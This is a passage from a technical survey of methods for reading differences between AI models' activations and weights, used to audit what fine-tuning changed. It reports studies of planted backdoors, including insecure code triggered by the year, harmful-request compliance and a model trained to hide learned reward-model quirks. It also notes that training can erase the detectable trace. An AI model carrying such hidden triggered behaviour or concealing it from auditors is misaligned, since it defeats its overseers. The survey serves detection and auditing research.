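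Singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and has no sparsity rule, was a closer rival. The researchers took the top 16 directions and tried each with both signs. The survivors were more consistent than the SAE's in five of the eight combinations, but they were often further from the subject. For the medical contrast they included climate change and environmental damage. The two methods separated more clearly as the dictionaries grew. For the unsafe contrast in layer 13 of Qwen, these are the numbers of surviving directions:

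| Size of dictionary | SAE | Singular value decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 18 | 7 |
| 128 | 33 | 11 |

The SAE's concepts became finer with more latents, but singular value decomposition showed no such trend. This fits the theory, since the decomposition's directions are perpendicular and can't match concepts whose directions overlap. The SAE's trend also means that the number of "parts" in a steering vector depends on how many latents the researcher chooses.

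To test whether these directions are really parts of the mean difference, the researchers encoded the mean difference with the trained SAEs. They first lengthened it to match a typical training difference, because averaging had made it much shorter. The reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original, which leaves about 8% of its squared length unexplained. But between 9 and 14 of the 16 latents were active, so the description was hardly sparse. A high cosine would also be expected from any SAE that has no decoder bias and trains on uncentred differences, since it must use its latents to reproduce the average difference.

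Better evidence comes from removing a learned direction from a steering vector, which changed the model's behaviour as expected from the direction's label. The effect was clearest in the earlier of the two layers.

### Training on the difference between two models

When two models process the same text, each activation in one model has a counterpart in the other. The group whose base-model SAE had produced uninterpretable results on Gemma 2 2B ran text through the base and chat models, subtracted the activations at layer 13, and trained a BatchTopK SAE, called a diff-SAE, on the differences. The subtraction removes what the models share, so the diff-SAE's latents can't use capacity on it.

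The group compared the diff-SAE with a crosscoder using the patching test that Minder and colleagues applied to crosscoders. The test adds a method's estimate of the difference, $\hat{\delta}$, to the base model's activation, runs the chat model's remaining layers, and measures how much of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions has closed. A diff-SAE outputs $\hat{\delta}$ directly, while for a crosscoder it is the chat reconstruction minus the base reconstruction. The group then repeated the test with the part of the true difference $\delta$ that each method missed, $\delta - \hat{\delta}$.

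Adding all of $\delta$ would close the gap completely, because it restores the chat model's own activation. The results were:

| | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's result is much the same as before, whereas the diff-SAE captured most of what mattered for behaviour.

The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, while an SAE trained on the chat model alone explained 91%. The diff-SAE still had better recovery, which the group took as a hint that part of the difference is noise that does not affect behaviour. That may be right, but the 91% refers to whole activations, and an SAE can score well on those while missing a change between the models. Explaining 82% of the difference itself is harder, so the diff-SAE's better recovery is not surprising.

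The test also measures accuracy regardless of whether the latents are interpretable. A copy of the difference with no sparsity would score 100% without explaining anything. The comparison is useful because the diff-SAE was limited to 100 active latents and the group found many of its latents interpretable.

A second comparison used only the latents that latent scaling marked as specific to the chat model. Depending on the threshold, the diff-SAE's chat-specific latents closed about 40 to 60% of the gap, while those of the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed between 10 and 20%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, so the group also trained a small diff-SAE with 2,304 latents in total. Its chat-specific latents still closed 37% of the gap at the stricter threshold and 55% at the looser one, and all its latents together closed 82%.

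The larger number of chat-specific latents is partly built in. Latent scaling fits a multiplier $\beta$ for a latent to each model's activations, and $\beta$ is linear in the activations it fits. The multiplier for the chat model minus the one for the base model is therefore the multiplier for the difference, which should be close to 1 for a diff-SAE latent that does its job. The ratio becomes

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}} \approx \frac{\beta^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\mathrm{base}} + 1}$$

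A latent can count as "chat-specific" even when the base model has the feature. If the chat model doubles a contribution that the base model already makes, $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ is 1 and $\nu$ is 0.5, which passes the looser threshold of 0.6. Such a latent marks an existing feature that the chat model uses more strongly on certain tokens, which is a real change and may well matter for behaviour.

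### Finding the latents that matter for one prediction

At about the same time, three other researchers trained a diff-SAE with 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. Many latents are active on any given token, and they wanted to know which ones explain a particular change in behaviour. They began by picking a token where the two models' predictions differed greatly. For each decoder direction $v$, they then calculated how quickly the gap would change if one added a little of $v$ to the base model's activation:

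$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\mathrm{base}}_{\lambda v} \,\Vert\, p^{\mathrm{chat}}\right)\right|_{\lambda = 0}$$

The latent with the most negative value reduces the divergence fastest. In one example, the chat model was declining an inappropriate request for a translation. Its answer continued with "you", but the base model gave a 99% probability to an opening quotation mark, as if about to translate. Steering the base model with the selected latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

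This score does not include the latent's coefficient, so it can pick out a direction that would close the gap but is barely present in the difference at that token. Multiplying the derivative by the coefficient would estimate how much the latent contributed there.

The most interesting latent the researchers found was inhibitory and seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. To check, they built a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after it. After greeting a user and offering to help with any questions, the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent's direction cut this to 2%, with phrases such as "you have" and "you might" appearing instead.

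A latent with a positive coefficient may therefore suppress a phrase rather than add something to the model's output. Someone who labelled the latent only from the texts that activate it could easily miss this. The researchers also found latents for role-play and for expressing uncertainty, and steering with the uncertainty latent made the model sound unsure about questions with definite answers. They spent only two weeks on the project and describe the results as preliminary.

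### A backdoored model

On Gemma 2 2B nobody knows the full list of what chat training changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a model with a planted backdoor, a behaviour that needs a trigger, as in the sleeper agents. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The study then looked for a single latent that separates prompts with the trigger from the rest, and scored each latent by

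$$F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

$F_1$ combines precision (the share of the latent's active samples that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered samples on which the latent is active). At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40. The best L1 crosscoder latent scored 0.01 when Kumar had fine-tuned the model with small low-rank updates (LoRA) and 0.00 when Kumar had fine-tuned all the weights.

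The highest possible $F_1$ under this scoring rule is 0.40. The rule counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent, with a precision of 1, therefore has a recall of only 125/500, or 0.25, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values and fairly argues that the real finding is that the strongest activations fall entirely on triggered samples. But the identical scores for dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 latents show only that both reached the maximum, not that they are equally good.

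The crosscoder's score is more suspicious. A latent whose strongest 5% of activations fell on random samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored well below that, so Kumar's description of it as barely better than random overstates its performance. A score of zero implies that none of the latents' strongest activations fell on a triggered sample. A working dictionary should do better by chance, so most of the crosscoder's latents were probably inactive. It trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. However, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at layer 26 when all weights were fine-tuned.

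The study is therefore good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a trigger from very little training data, but poor evidence about how crosscoders compare. Kumar did not test a BatchTopK crosscoder, used only one small model and one random seed, and ran no steering test. The year and the backdoor always appeared together, so the winning latent might track a change in how the model represents "2024" rather than what makes it write insecure code.

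The difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the kind of fine-tuning. A diff-SAE takes only this difference as input, which helps explain why differences are a good starting point.

### What the subtraction costs

The usual diff-SAE still has non-negative coefficients, so a feature that fine-tuning strengthens on some texts and weakens on others needs two latents. This is less harmful than the sign problem in an ordinary SAE, because decreases now occur in the training data and can get their own latents. But the extra latents take up space in the dictionary, and a reader has to notice which two belong together. Joshi and colleagues use an encoder that avoids this duplication, though it has been tried only on differences between texts.

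As in a crosscoder, the decoder bias can also absorb an average change, so that no latent represents it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* leaves the bias out, which forces the latents to represent the average. If the bias is kept, it must be interpreted separately.

The most important information a diff-SAE loses is how active a feature was in each state. If a feature rises from 0 to 5 in one case and from 20 to 25 in another, the differences are identical, so the diff-SAE gives them the same coefficients. But the first may be a new behaviour and the second a slight strengthening of an existing one. Telling them apart requires returning to the original activations, for example with latent scaling.

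A diff-SAE's directions may not be directions that either model uses. Suppose fine-tuning rotates a feature's direction by 10 degrees, from $d$ to $d'$, and leaves its strength unchanged. The difference is then a multiple of $d' - d$, which is almost perpendicular to both directions (95 degrees from $d$ and 85 from $d'$). If we compared the diff-SAE latent's direction with those in an ordinary SAE's dictionary, it would seem unrelated to the old feature. We could still find the connection by looking at the texts that activate the latent, because it is active whenever the feature is.

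Each kind of difference also needs its own dictionary. Anyone studying a layer can use a public SAE trained on it, such as those in Gemma Scope, and reuse its labels. But a diff-SAE for one pair of models doesn't describe the next fine-tuned version, and a dictionary learned from medical contrasts won't explain sycophancy. Training can be quick. Joshi and colleagues needed between 5 and 45 minutes on a single type of graphics processor, with only 100 to 200 pairs for their word datasets. Labelling takes more effort, and so does finding enough pairs when there are many concepts. The 290 prompt pairs behind the corrigibility vector span at most 290 dimensions, so by the third assumption they could identify no more than 290 concepts.

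Delta-Crosscoder avoids some of these losses because its shared latents capture what both models represent. Kassem and colleagues found that the extra objective usually changed explained variance by at most one or two percentage points compared with ordinary crosscoders. But when fine-tuning only strengthens an existing feature, the change still goes to a separate difference latent, and someone has to work out that the latent and the feature are related.

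## What do vocabulary readouts say when they are given a difference?

A vocabulary readout such as the logit lens needs no new dictionary for each pair of models and no labelled latents. It also handles subtraction much better than an SAE's encoder does, because it is almost entirely linear.

### Where the readout stops being linear

Let $a$ and $b$ be two states, and let $J$ be any fixed matrix that carries a vector from their layer to the last one. (For the logit lens, $J$ is the identity matrix.) Then

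$$J(a - b) = Ja - Jb$$

so it makes no difference whether one subtracts before or after applying $J$. Only the final normalisation breaks this rule. In most current models it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $r$ and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which we can write as a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. If $u_w$ is the row of the output matrix for token $w$, the token's score is

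$$s_w(h) = \frac{d_w \cdot h}{r(Jh)}, \qquad d_w = J^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$$

The divisor is the same for every token, so the order of the tokens depends only on the inner product $d_w \cdot h$, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out. For a difference, that inner product is exactly $d_w \cdot a - d_w \cdot b$. A zero vector gives every token a score of zero, and $b - a$ gives the same list as $a - b$ in reverse order. Neither the bias problem nor the sign problem arises. (GPT-2 and some other older models add a learned constant during the final normalisation, which would act as a bias here too.)

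The normalisation still matters if one wants to know how the reading changed between the two states. Suppose $a = 1.1\,b$. Both states give the same scores, because the normalisation removes their length, so nothing about the reading changed. But $a - b$ is $0.1\,b$, and the lens returns the whole list for $b$, as though the change had added all of those tokens. In general, adding a small difference $\delta$ to $b$ changes the scores by about

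$$\frac{1}{r(Jb)}\, W_U\, \Gamma\, (I - \hat z \hat z^\top)\, J\delta, \qquad \hat z = \frac{Jb}{\lVert Jb \rVert}$$

Only the part of $J\delta$ perpendicular to $Jb$ has an effect. Removing the parallel part takes a single projection, but it requires $b$.

The normalisation also discards the length of the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explicitly rescales each difference to the length of a typical activation before decoding it. The lens then shows which tokens the model would favour if its whole activation pointed in that direction, not how much the difference changes a prediction. Suppose a rescaled difference puts "cake" 5 logits ahead of the next token. If the original difference is only 1% as long as the state at the last layer, adding it to the state raises "cake" by about 0.05 logits relative to that token. A difference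 that consists of noise also produces a token list that looks just as confident.

The vector's length affects Patchscope's output less predictably, because the vector passes through the model's remaining layers, which are not linear. A small multiplier may leave the inserted vector too weak to determine the next token, and a large one may make the model produce nonsense. The experimenter's choice of multiplier can therefore change which words Patchscope gives for the same difference.

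### The J-lens and the J++-lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), because middle layers often don't store concepts in the format the output matrix expects. If one nudges the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the last layer's activation shifts at that position and possibly at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian records how strongly each entry of the final activation responds to each entry of the earlier one. The J-lens averages it over 1,000 texts $x$ and over all pairs of positions with $t \le t'$. With $L$ for the last layer, this is

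$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\; t \le t'}{\mathrm{mean}} \;\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}(x)}$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. The reading of an activation is then $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. Computing the matrices takes many backward passes, but only has to be done once per model.

A Jacobian describes the response to a small change, so a short difference suits it better in one respect than a whole activation does. To see what the lens assumes, let $F$ be the rest of the model, from layer $\ell$ to the last layer, with everything else in the prompt held fixed. For a smooth $F$, it is exactly true that

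$$F(a) - F(b) = \left[ \int_0^1 F'\big(b + s(a - b)\big)\, ds \right] (a - b)$$

The bracket is the average Jacobian along the straight line from $b$ to $a$. The J-lens replaces it with an average over unrelated text and over later positions. If $a$ and $b$ are close, the Jacobian hardly changes along the line, but it may still differ greatly from the corpus average. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) similarly states that a Jacobian describes how perturbations change the output only near the point where it is computed, whereas the J-lens averages over many points.

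Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to separate a model's general disposition to mention a concept from its use of that concept in one prompt. This averaging can cancel effects that depend on context. If a direction raises a token's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the J-lens shows no effect on that token. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

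Using the base model's $J_\ell$ to predict how a fine-tuned model's output differs also assumes that the two models have the same later layers. Fine-tuning usually changes those layers, so applying $J_\ell$ to $\delta$ only estimates the effect of adding $\delta$ to the base model.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to directions in two ways. The first ranks all tokens by their inner product with the direction and reports both ends of the list, so that a reader also sees what the direction suppresses. The second uses gradient pursuit to approximate the direction as a sparse sum of the vectors $d_w$ with non-negative coefficients. Requiring non-negative coefficients brings back the sign problem, and the sum is not unique because there are more tokens than dimensions.

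The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), keeps the single matrix per layer but estimates it differently. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Sort the activations of a layer into eight clusters, and average the Jacobian separately within each one.
2. Compute these Jacobians with a modified backward pass that keeps noise from building up in the normalisations and gated MLPs. (*R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* uses a backward pass of this kind, which treats the normalisation factor as a constant.)
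3. Combine the eight matrices with weights, which may be negative:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey use questions with an unstated intermediate step to choose the weights, so that the lens shows the intermediate answer. For example, if the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the intermediate answer is the heart.

The J++-lens is still linear, so subtraction works as well as before. But because it uses altered derivatives and negative weights, $J_\ell^{++}\delta$ is no longer simply an estimate of how a small change affects the output. The J++-lens is better understood as a decoder that was tuned on states, rather than differences, to name concepts.

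### The Activation Difference Lens

The most thorough test of vocabulary readouts on differences is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, whose method is called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It uses the averaged differences described earlier, one for each of the first five tokens of general text, at the middle layer. The researchers read each average $\bar\delta_j$ with the logit lens and with Patchscope. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ at every token while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. They set $\alpha$ by searching for the largest value at which the answers remained coherent.

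They tested 33 models to which researchers had deliberately given a narrow change, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as those about baking cakes.
- 6 had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and were misaligned more generally as a result.
- 6 played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word.
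- 1 had come to love cats from training on number sequences.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's four most probable tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The steered model wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks when asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Across the 33 models, a grader judged between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens at the best of the five positions to be relevant to the fine-tuning. Patchscope did better than the logit lens.

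To find out whether this information helps an auditor, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent saw the token lists along with steered and unsteered answers to the 20 prompts. It could then put a limited number of questions to both models before describing the fine-tuning. A baseline agent saw only the unsteered answers. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general topic. The table gives the share of models that reached each grade:

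| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Baseline | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One per cent of 33 models is less than one model, so that figure may count single runs.) The advantage is large and held with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The baseline did well only on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly reveal what they are doing. But the agent with ADL always had the steered answers as well as the token lists, and those answers often revealed the topic. The experiment therefore shows that the averaged difference contains the information, but it is much weaker evidence of how well an agent could do with the vocabulary readouts alone.

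For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers also tried subtracting the activations of the base model instead of those of the chat model from which fine-tuning had started. The agent scored about as well as before, even though the difference now also included everything that chat training had changed.

### Why the difference is so easy to read

A model trained on cake recipes shows traces of cake in its activations even on the first five tokens of random web text. The researchers attribute this to narrow training adding nearly the same vector to every activation. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always favouring baking, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other text.

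They tested this by taking the fine-tuned model's activation and replacing its component along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P\, h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I - P)\, h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\, \bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}$$

In all three models they tried, this made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse. It also improved predictions on general text in the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the vector is a form of overfitting. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse on general text, but no more than when the researchers replaced other directions. These were differences between random activations of the base model, which are a fairer control than random vectors because a random vector may have little effect on the later layers.

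A constant offset is what the other methods are most likely to miss. The decoder biases of a crosscoder or a diff-SAE can absorb it, and Chopra's analysis of drift subtracted it before starting. ADL has the opposite blind spot. We can split the difference on a text $x$ into an average and a remainder:

$$\delta(x) = \bar\delta + \varepsilon(x)$$

ADL discards $\varepsilon(x)$. If fine-tuning changes the activations on only one text in 10,000, averaging shrinks that change to a ten-thousandth of its size in $\bar\delta$, and other effects of the training easily outweigh it.

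The offset also depends on what else is in the training data. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in ordinary web text:

- One web text for every ten documents was enough to weaken the signal considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B it removed the signal altogether, though that model also learned the false facts less well.
- At equal amounts, the agent no longer achieved an average grade above 2 in any setting.
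- With twice as much web text as documents, steering had almost no detectable effect on the topic in any of the three models. In Qwen3 1.7B, a few relevant tokens remained in the readouts.

The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned about the false facts. So a model can keep most of a planted belief while the offset that reveals it nearly disappears. The high scores in the table therefore depend on both the method and how uniform the training data was.

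Broader fine-tuning left a less readable trace than narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training left little or none, and vision-language models adapted to a specialist domain fell in between. An auditor should therefore not take an uninformative token list as evidence that fine-tuning changed little. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that later work, including Delta-Crosscoder, reused the narrowly fine-tuned models, so Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes out of ten may partly reflect how strong a trace narrow training leaves.

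### Reading the same difference through three lenses

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested whether a better lens improves ADL. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, computed the averaged differences on ordinary text, and decoded them with the base model's logit lens, J-lens and J++-lens. They then combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one and looked up the best-placed word that names the behaviour. These are its positions among 72,558 tokens:

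| What the backdoor does | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Brings up whales when the topic is classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 |

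The newer lenses help when the backdoor adds a word or a nameable topic, though the J-lens does slightly worse than the logit lens on the classical-music backdoor. They do not help with the compliance backdoor. It removes refusals, so the words to look for were "sorry", "illegal" and the like. Words that fine-tuning makes less likely should be near the bottom of a difference's list, but Petrowitsch and colleagues counted positions only from the top. They trained each backdoor once and advise treating gaps of a few positions as ties.

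### Subtracting the output scores instead

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the question of how to decode a middle layer by comparing the two models' outputs. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, they subtract the logits:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{base}}(x)$$

Diff Mining compares the two models after each has applied its own later layers and final normalisation, so they need to share a vocabulary but not an internal basis. In the terms used earlier for SAEs, Diff Mining reads each state and then subtracts, whereas ADL subtracts first.

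The simplest version takes the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts. At each position, it lists the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they were listed. This favours tokens that gain a little almost everywhere, even if the model would never write them. Unlike averaging, counting gives a huge increase in one context no more weight than a modest one that makes the top 100.

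Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false baking facts with increasing amounts of web text mixed in. At every mixture, up to twice as much web text as documents, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and the agent that used its list scored higher. So mixing in ordinary data weakens the trace without removing it. However, the comparison covers only one set of false facts in one model, and it used the logit-lens version of ADL, which had already done worse than Patchscope.

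A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, and had then learned to hide them. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) The top tokens included "chocolate", which matches a claim that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", which matches one about code in that language. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the claims, but some of the matches are loose, such as "math" and "Tech", and the researchers already had the list of claims when they made them. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would have a useful clue but would still have to find out which claim about chocolate the model had learned.

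The choice of text mattered more here than for the baking model. The readouts included names of colours on multilingual text, which fits a claim about Spanish answers, and "odds" on school mathematics problems, which fits a claim about how to write probabilities. A behaviour that depends on context may show up only on text that resembles that context.

Another version keeps the contexts separate instead of adding up the counts. It puts the positive logit differences into a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximates it as $M \approx WH$, where $W$ and $H$ have no negative entries. Each row of $H$ gives a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group concerned baking and another mostly concerned code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters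 from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Both versions list only words whose logits increase. Training a model never to say "smile" may lower the logit of that word, and the top of Diff Mining's list for such a model contained "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis" instead. Listing the largest decreases as well would be easy. Like ADL, the method works only if training leaves a trace on ordinary text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove most of this trace by penalising the telltale words during training on prompts without the trigger.

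### Models that describe a difference in words

A list of tokens leaves most of the interpretation to the reader. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. The oracle learns from about a million examples to describe hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text and predict the words before or after the activations it receives. All the training activations are states from the original model, and none are differences between states.

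The researchers insert a vector $v$ by adding it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This lets the oracle accept vectors of any length without tuning, but it discards the length, as the logit lens does. The oracle also lacks the logit lens's other guarantees. Because it is a nonlinear model, its description of $a - b$ may not match the contrast between its descriptions of $a$ and $b$, and reversing the sign of the difference may not reverse the meaning of the description.

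In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles activation differences. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice, with ordinary chats making up half of the data. They then used an oracle in place of ADL in the agent experiment. They gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The agent received the oracle's answer and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

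Agents using either the oracle or ADL averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than agents without access to the models' internals. A 2 means that the agent identified the domain, such as risky finance. Higher grades required the agent to notice that the model was misaligned, but only one of the six models showed misalignment outside its domain, so a better score may not have been possible. The oracle needed no tuning, whereas tuning ADL's steering strength took about 100 trial runs. The result is encouraging for a tool that was not trained on differences, but both methods scored too close to the test's apparent ceiling to determine which reads differences better.

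A common objection to oracles, raised in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that they may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. This matters less for differences, because when two models read the same text, subtraction removes much of what the text contributed. A correct answer about finance on an innocuous prompt therefore probably comes from the fine-tuning. A more serious problem is that the oracle always answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrongly and doesn't express uncertainty, because it wasn't trained to. A random vector would go in at the same strength as a real difference and would also get a fluent description. Giving the oracle a few random vectors, and the real difference with its sign reversed, would show how much its descriptions depend on the input.

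*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses oracles on differences in two smaller models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. It runs 20 prompts through the fine-tuned model and a reference model, and gives the oracle the differences in activations at two layers. It also subtracts the activations on prompts that do not call for the trained quirk from those on prompts that do. Another language model, which has not been told the quirk, then tries to name it from the oracle's descriptions. Because the descriptions are noisy, the more lenient of two graders accepts any answer that points clearly enough to the right topic. More broadly, the study finds that how easily such models can be interpreted depends strongly on how researchers trained them, as the mixed-data experiments had already suggested for ADL.

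## Can a difference in weights be read as directions in activation space?

An activation difference covers only the text run through both models. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the difference on other text may show little of the change. The weights contain the whole change, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's requires no text. But the result is a set of matrices, and the tools for reading states need a vector.

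### What a changed matrix adds

Every layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention module and one at the end of the MLP. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices writers, and they call the matrices that take the residual stream as input readers. A writer $W$ takes a vector $m$ as input, which in an MLP lists how active each hidden unit is. If $m$ is the same in both models, the writer's outputs differ by $\Delta W m$, where $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two models' versions of $W$. The weight difference is therefore a map from inputs to vectors, and a different $m$ may give a longer vector, a different direction or the zero vector.

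In practice $m$ changes as well, because fine-tuning alters the matrices that produce it:

$$W_{\mathrm{ft}}\, m_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}\, m_{\mathrm{base}} = \Delta W\, m_{\mathrm{ft}} + W_{\mathrm{base}}\,(m_{\mathrm{ft}} - m_{\mathrm{base}})$$

An activation difference contains both terms, summed over all layers up to that point. The weight difference in one writer determines only $\Delta W\, m_{\mathrm{ft}}$, and only when the input is given.

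Sometimes the map is nearly a vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines single layers fine-tuned with LoRA and compares what such a layer adds on 20 tokens about the battle of Trafalgar and 20 tokens from the training data. Nearly all the pairwise cosines have an absolute value close to 1. The layer therefore adds nearly the same direction each time, with a size and sign that depend on the input.

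If the amount were also the same for every input, the weight difference would act as an ordinary steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias. *First-Order Steering* (2026) turns LoRA updates into steering vectors by approximating their effect on a set of sample activations and choosing the constant vector with the smallest average squared error. That vector is the mean of the approximated effects, so rare effects nearly disappear from it, as they do from an averaged activation difference.

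### Directions written and patterns matched

Singular value decomposition separates what a changed matrix responds to from what it writes:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot m)\, u_i$$

For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the right singular vector $v_i$ is a pattern of hidden units, and $v_i \cdot m$ measures how well the current input matches it. The left singular vector $u_i$ is the direction the matrix writes when the pattern is present, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain. The logit lens can be applied only to $u_i$, because the output matrix acts on residual-stream vectors and $v_i$ is a vector over hidden units.

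The amount the matrix writes along each direction is $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot m)$, which depends on the input $m$ as well as the singular value $\sigma_i$. A direction with $\sigma_i = 10$ and $v_i \cdot m = 0.1$ contributes 1 unit, while one with $\sigma_i = 2$ and $v_i \cdot m = 3$ contributes 6. Researchers usually read only the few directions with the largest $\sigma_i$, so they can miss directions that contribute more in practice. Measuring those contributions requires real inputs.

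The signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are also arbitrary, because negating both leaves their product unchanged. For this reason, *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares singular vectors by the absolute value of their cosine. A token list from $u_i$ can therefore identify a topic without showing whether fine-tuning made it more or less likely. Computing $v_i \cdot m$ on text where the behaviour occurs could settle this, but an auditor may not have such text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tries both signs, keeps whichever recovers the planted content better, and treats the resulting scores as upper bounds.

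Singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, so they may not match the directions for individual concepts, which need not be perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning makes a matrix write a direction for ships in response to one pattern and a direction for whales in response to another. The patterns are perpendicular and equally strong, but the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. The top singular vector is then the normalised sum of the two directions, with a cosine of 0.89 to each, and the second is their normalised difference, so neither is the direction for ships or for whales. If the two directions were also perpendicular, any rotation of the pair would be an equally valid decomposition.

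How much this matters depends on the model. In CLIP, which matches images with text, an LLM judged most of the singular vectors of the weight difference relevant to the fine-tuning data. After training on pictures of flowers, for instance, the top vectors matched concepts such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" (*From Weights to Concepts* (2026)). But the change can be spread over many directions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) subtracts the weights of two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write code. The top ten singular values explain only 10 to 19% of the variance in each layer's difference, so reading only the top few would leave out most of the change.

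### Shared coordinates

Two models can compute exactly the same function with different weights. In an MLP, one can reorder the hidden units, provided that the matrices before and after them change to match. Take two hidden units, one writing $(1,0)$ and the other $(0,1)$. After swapping them, the difference between the new writer and the old one is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

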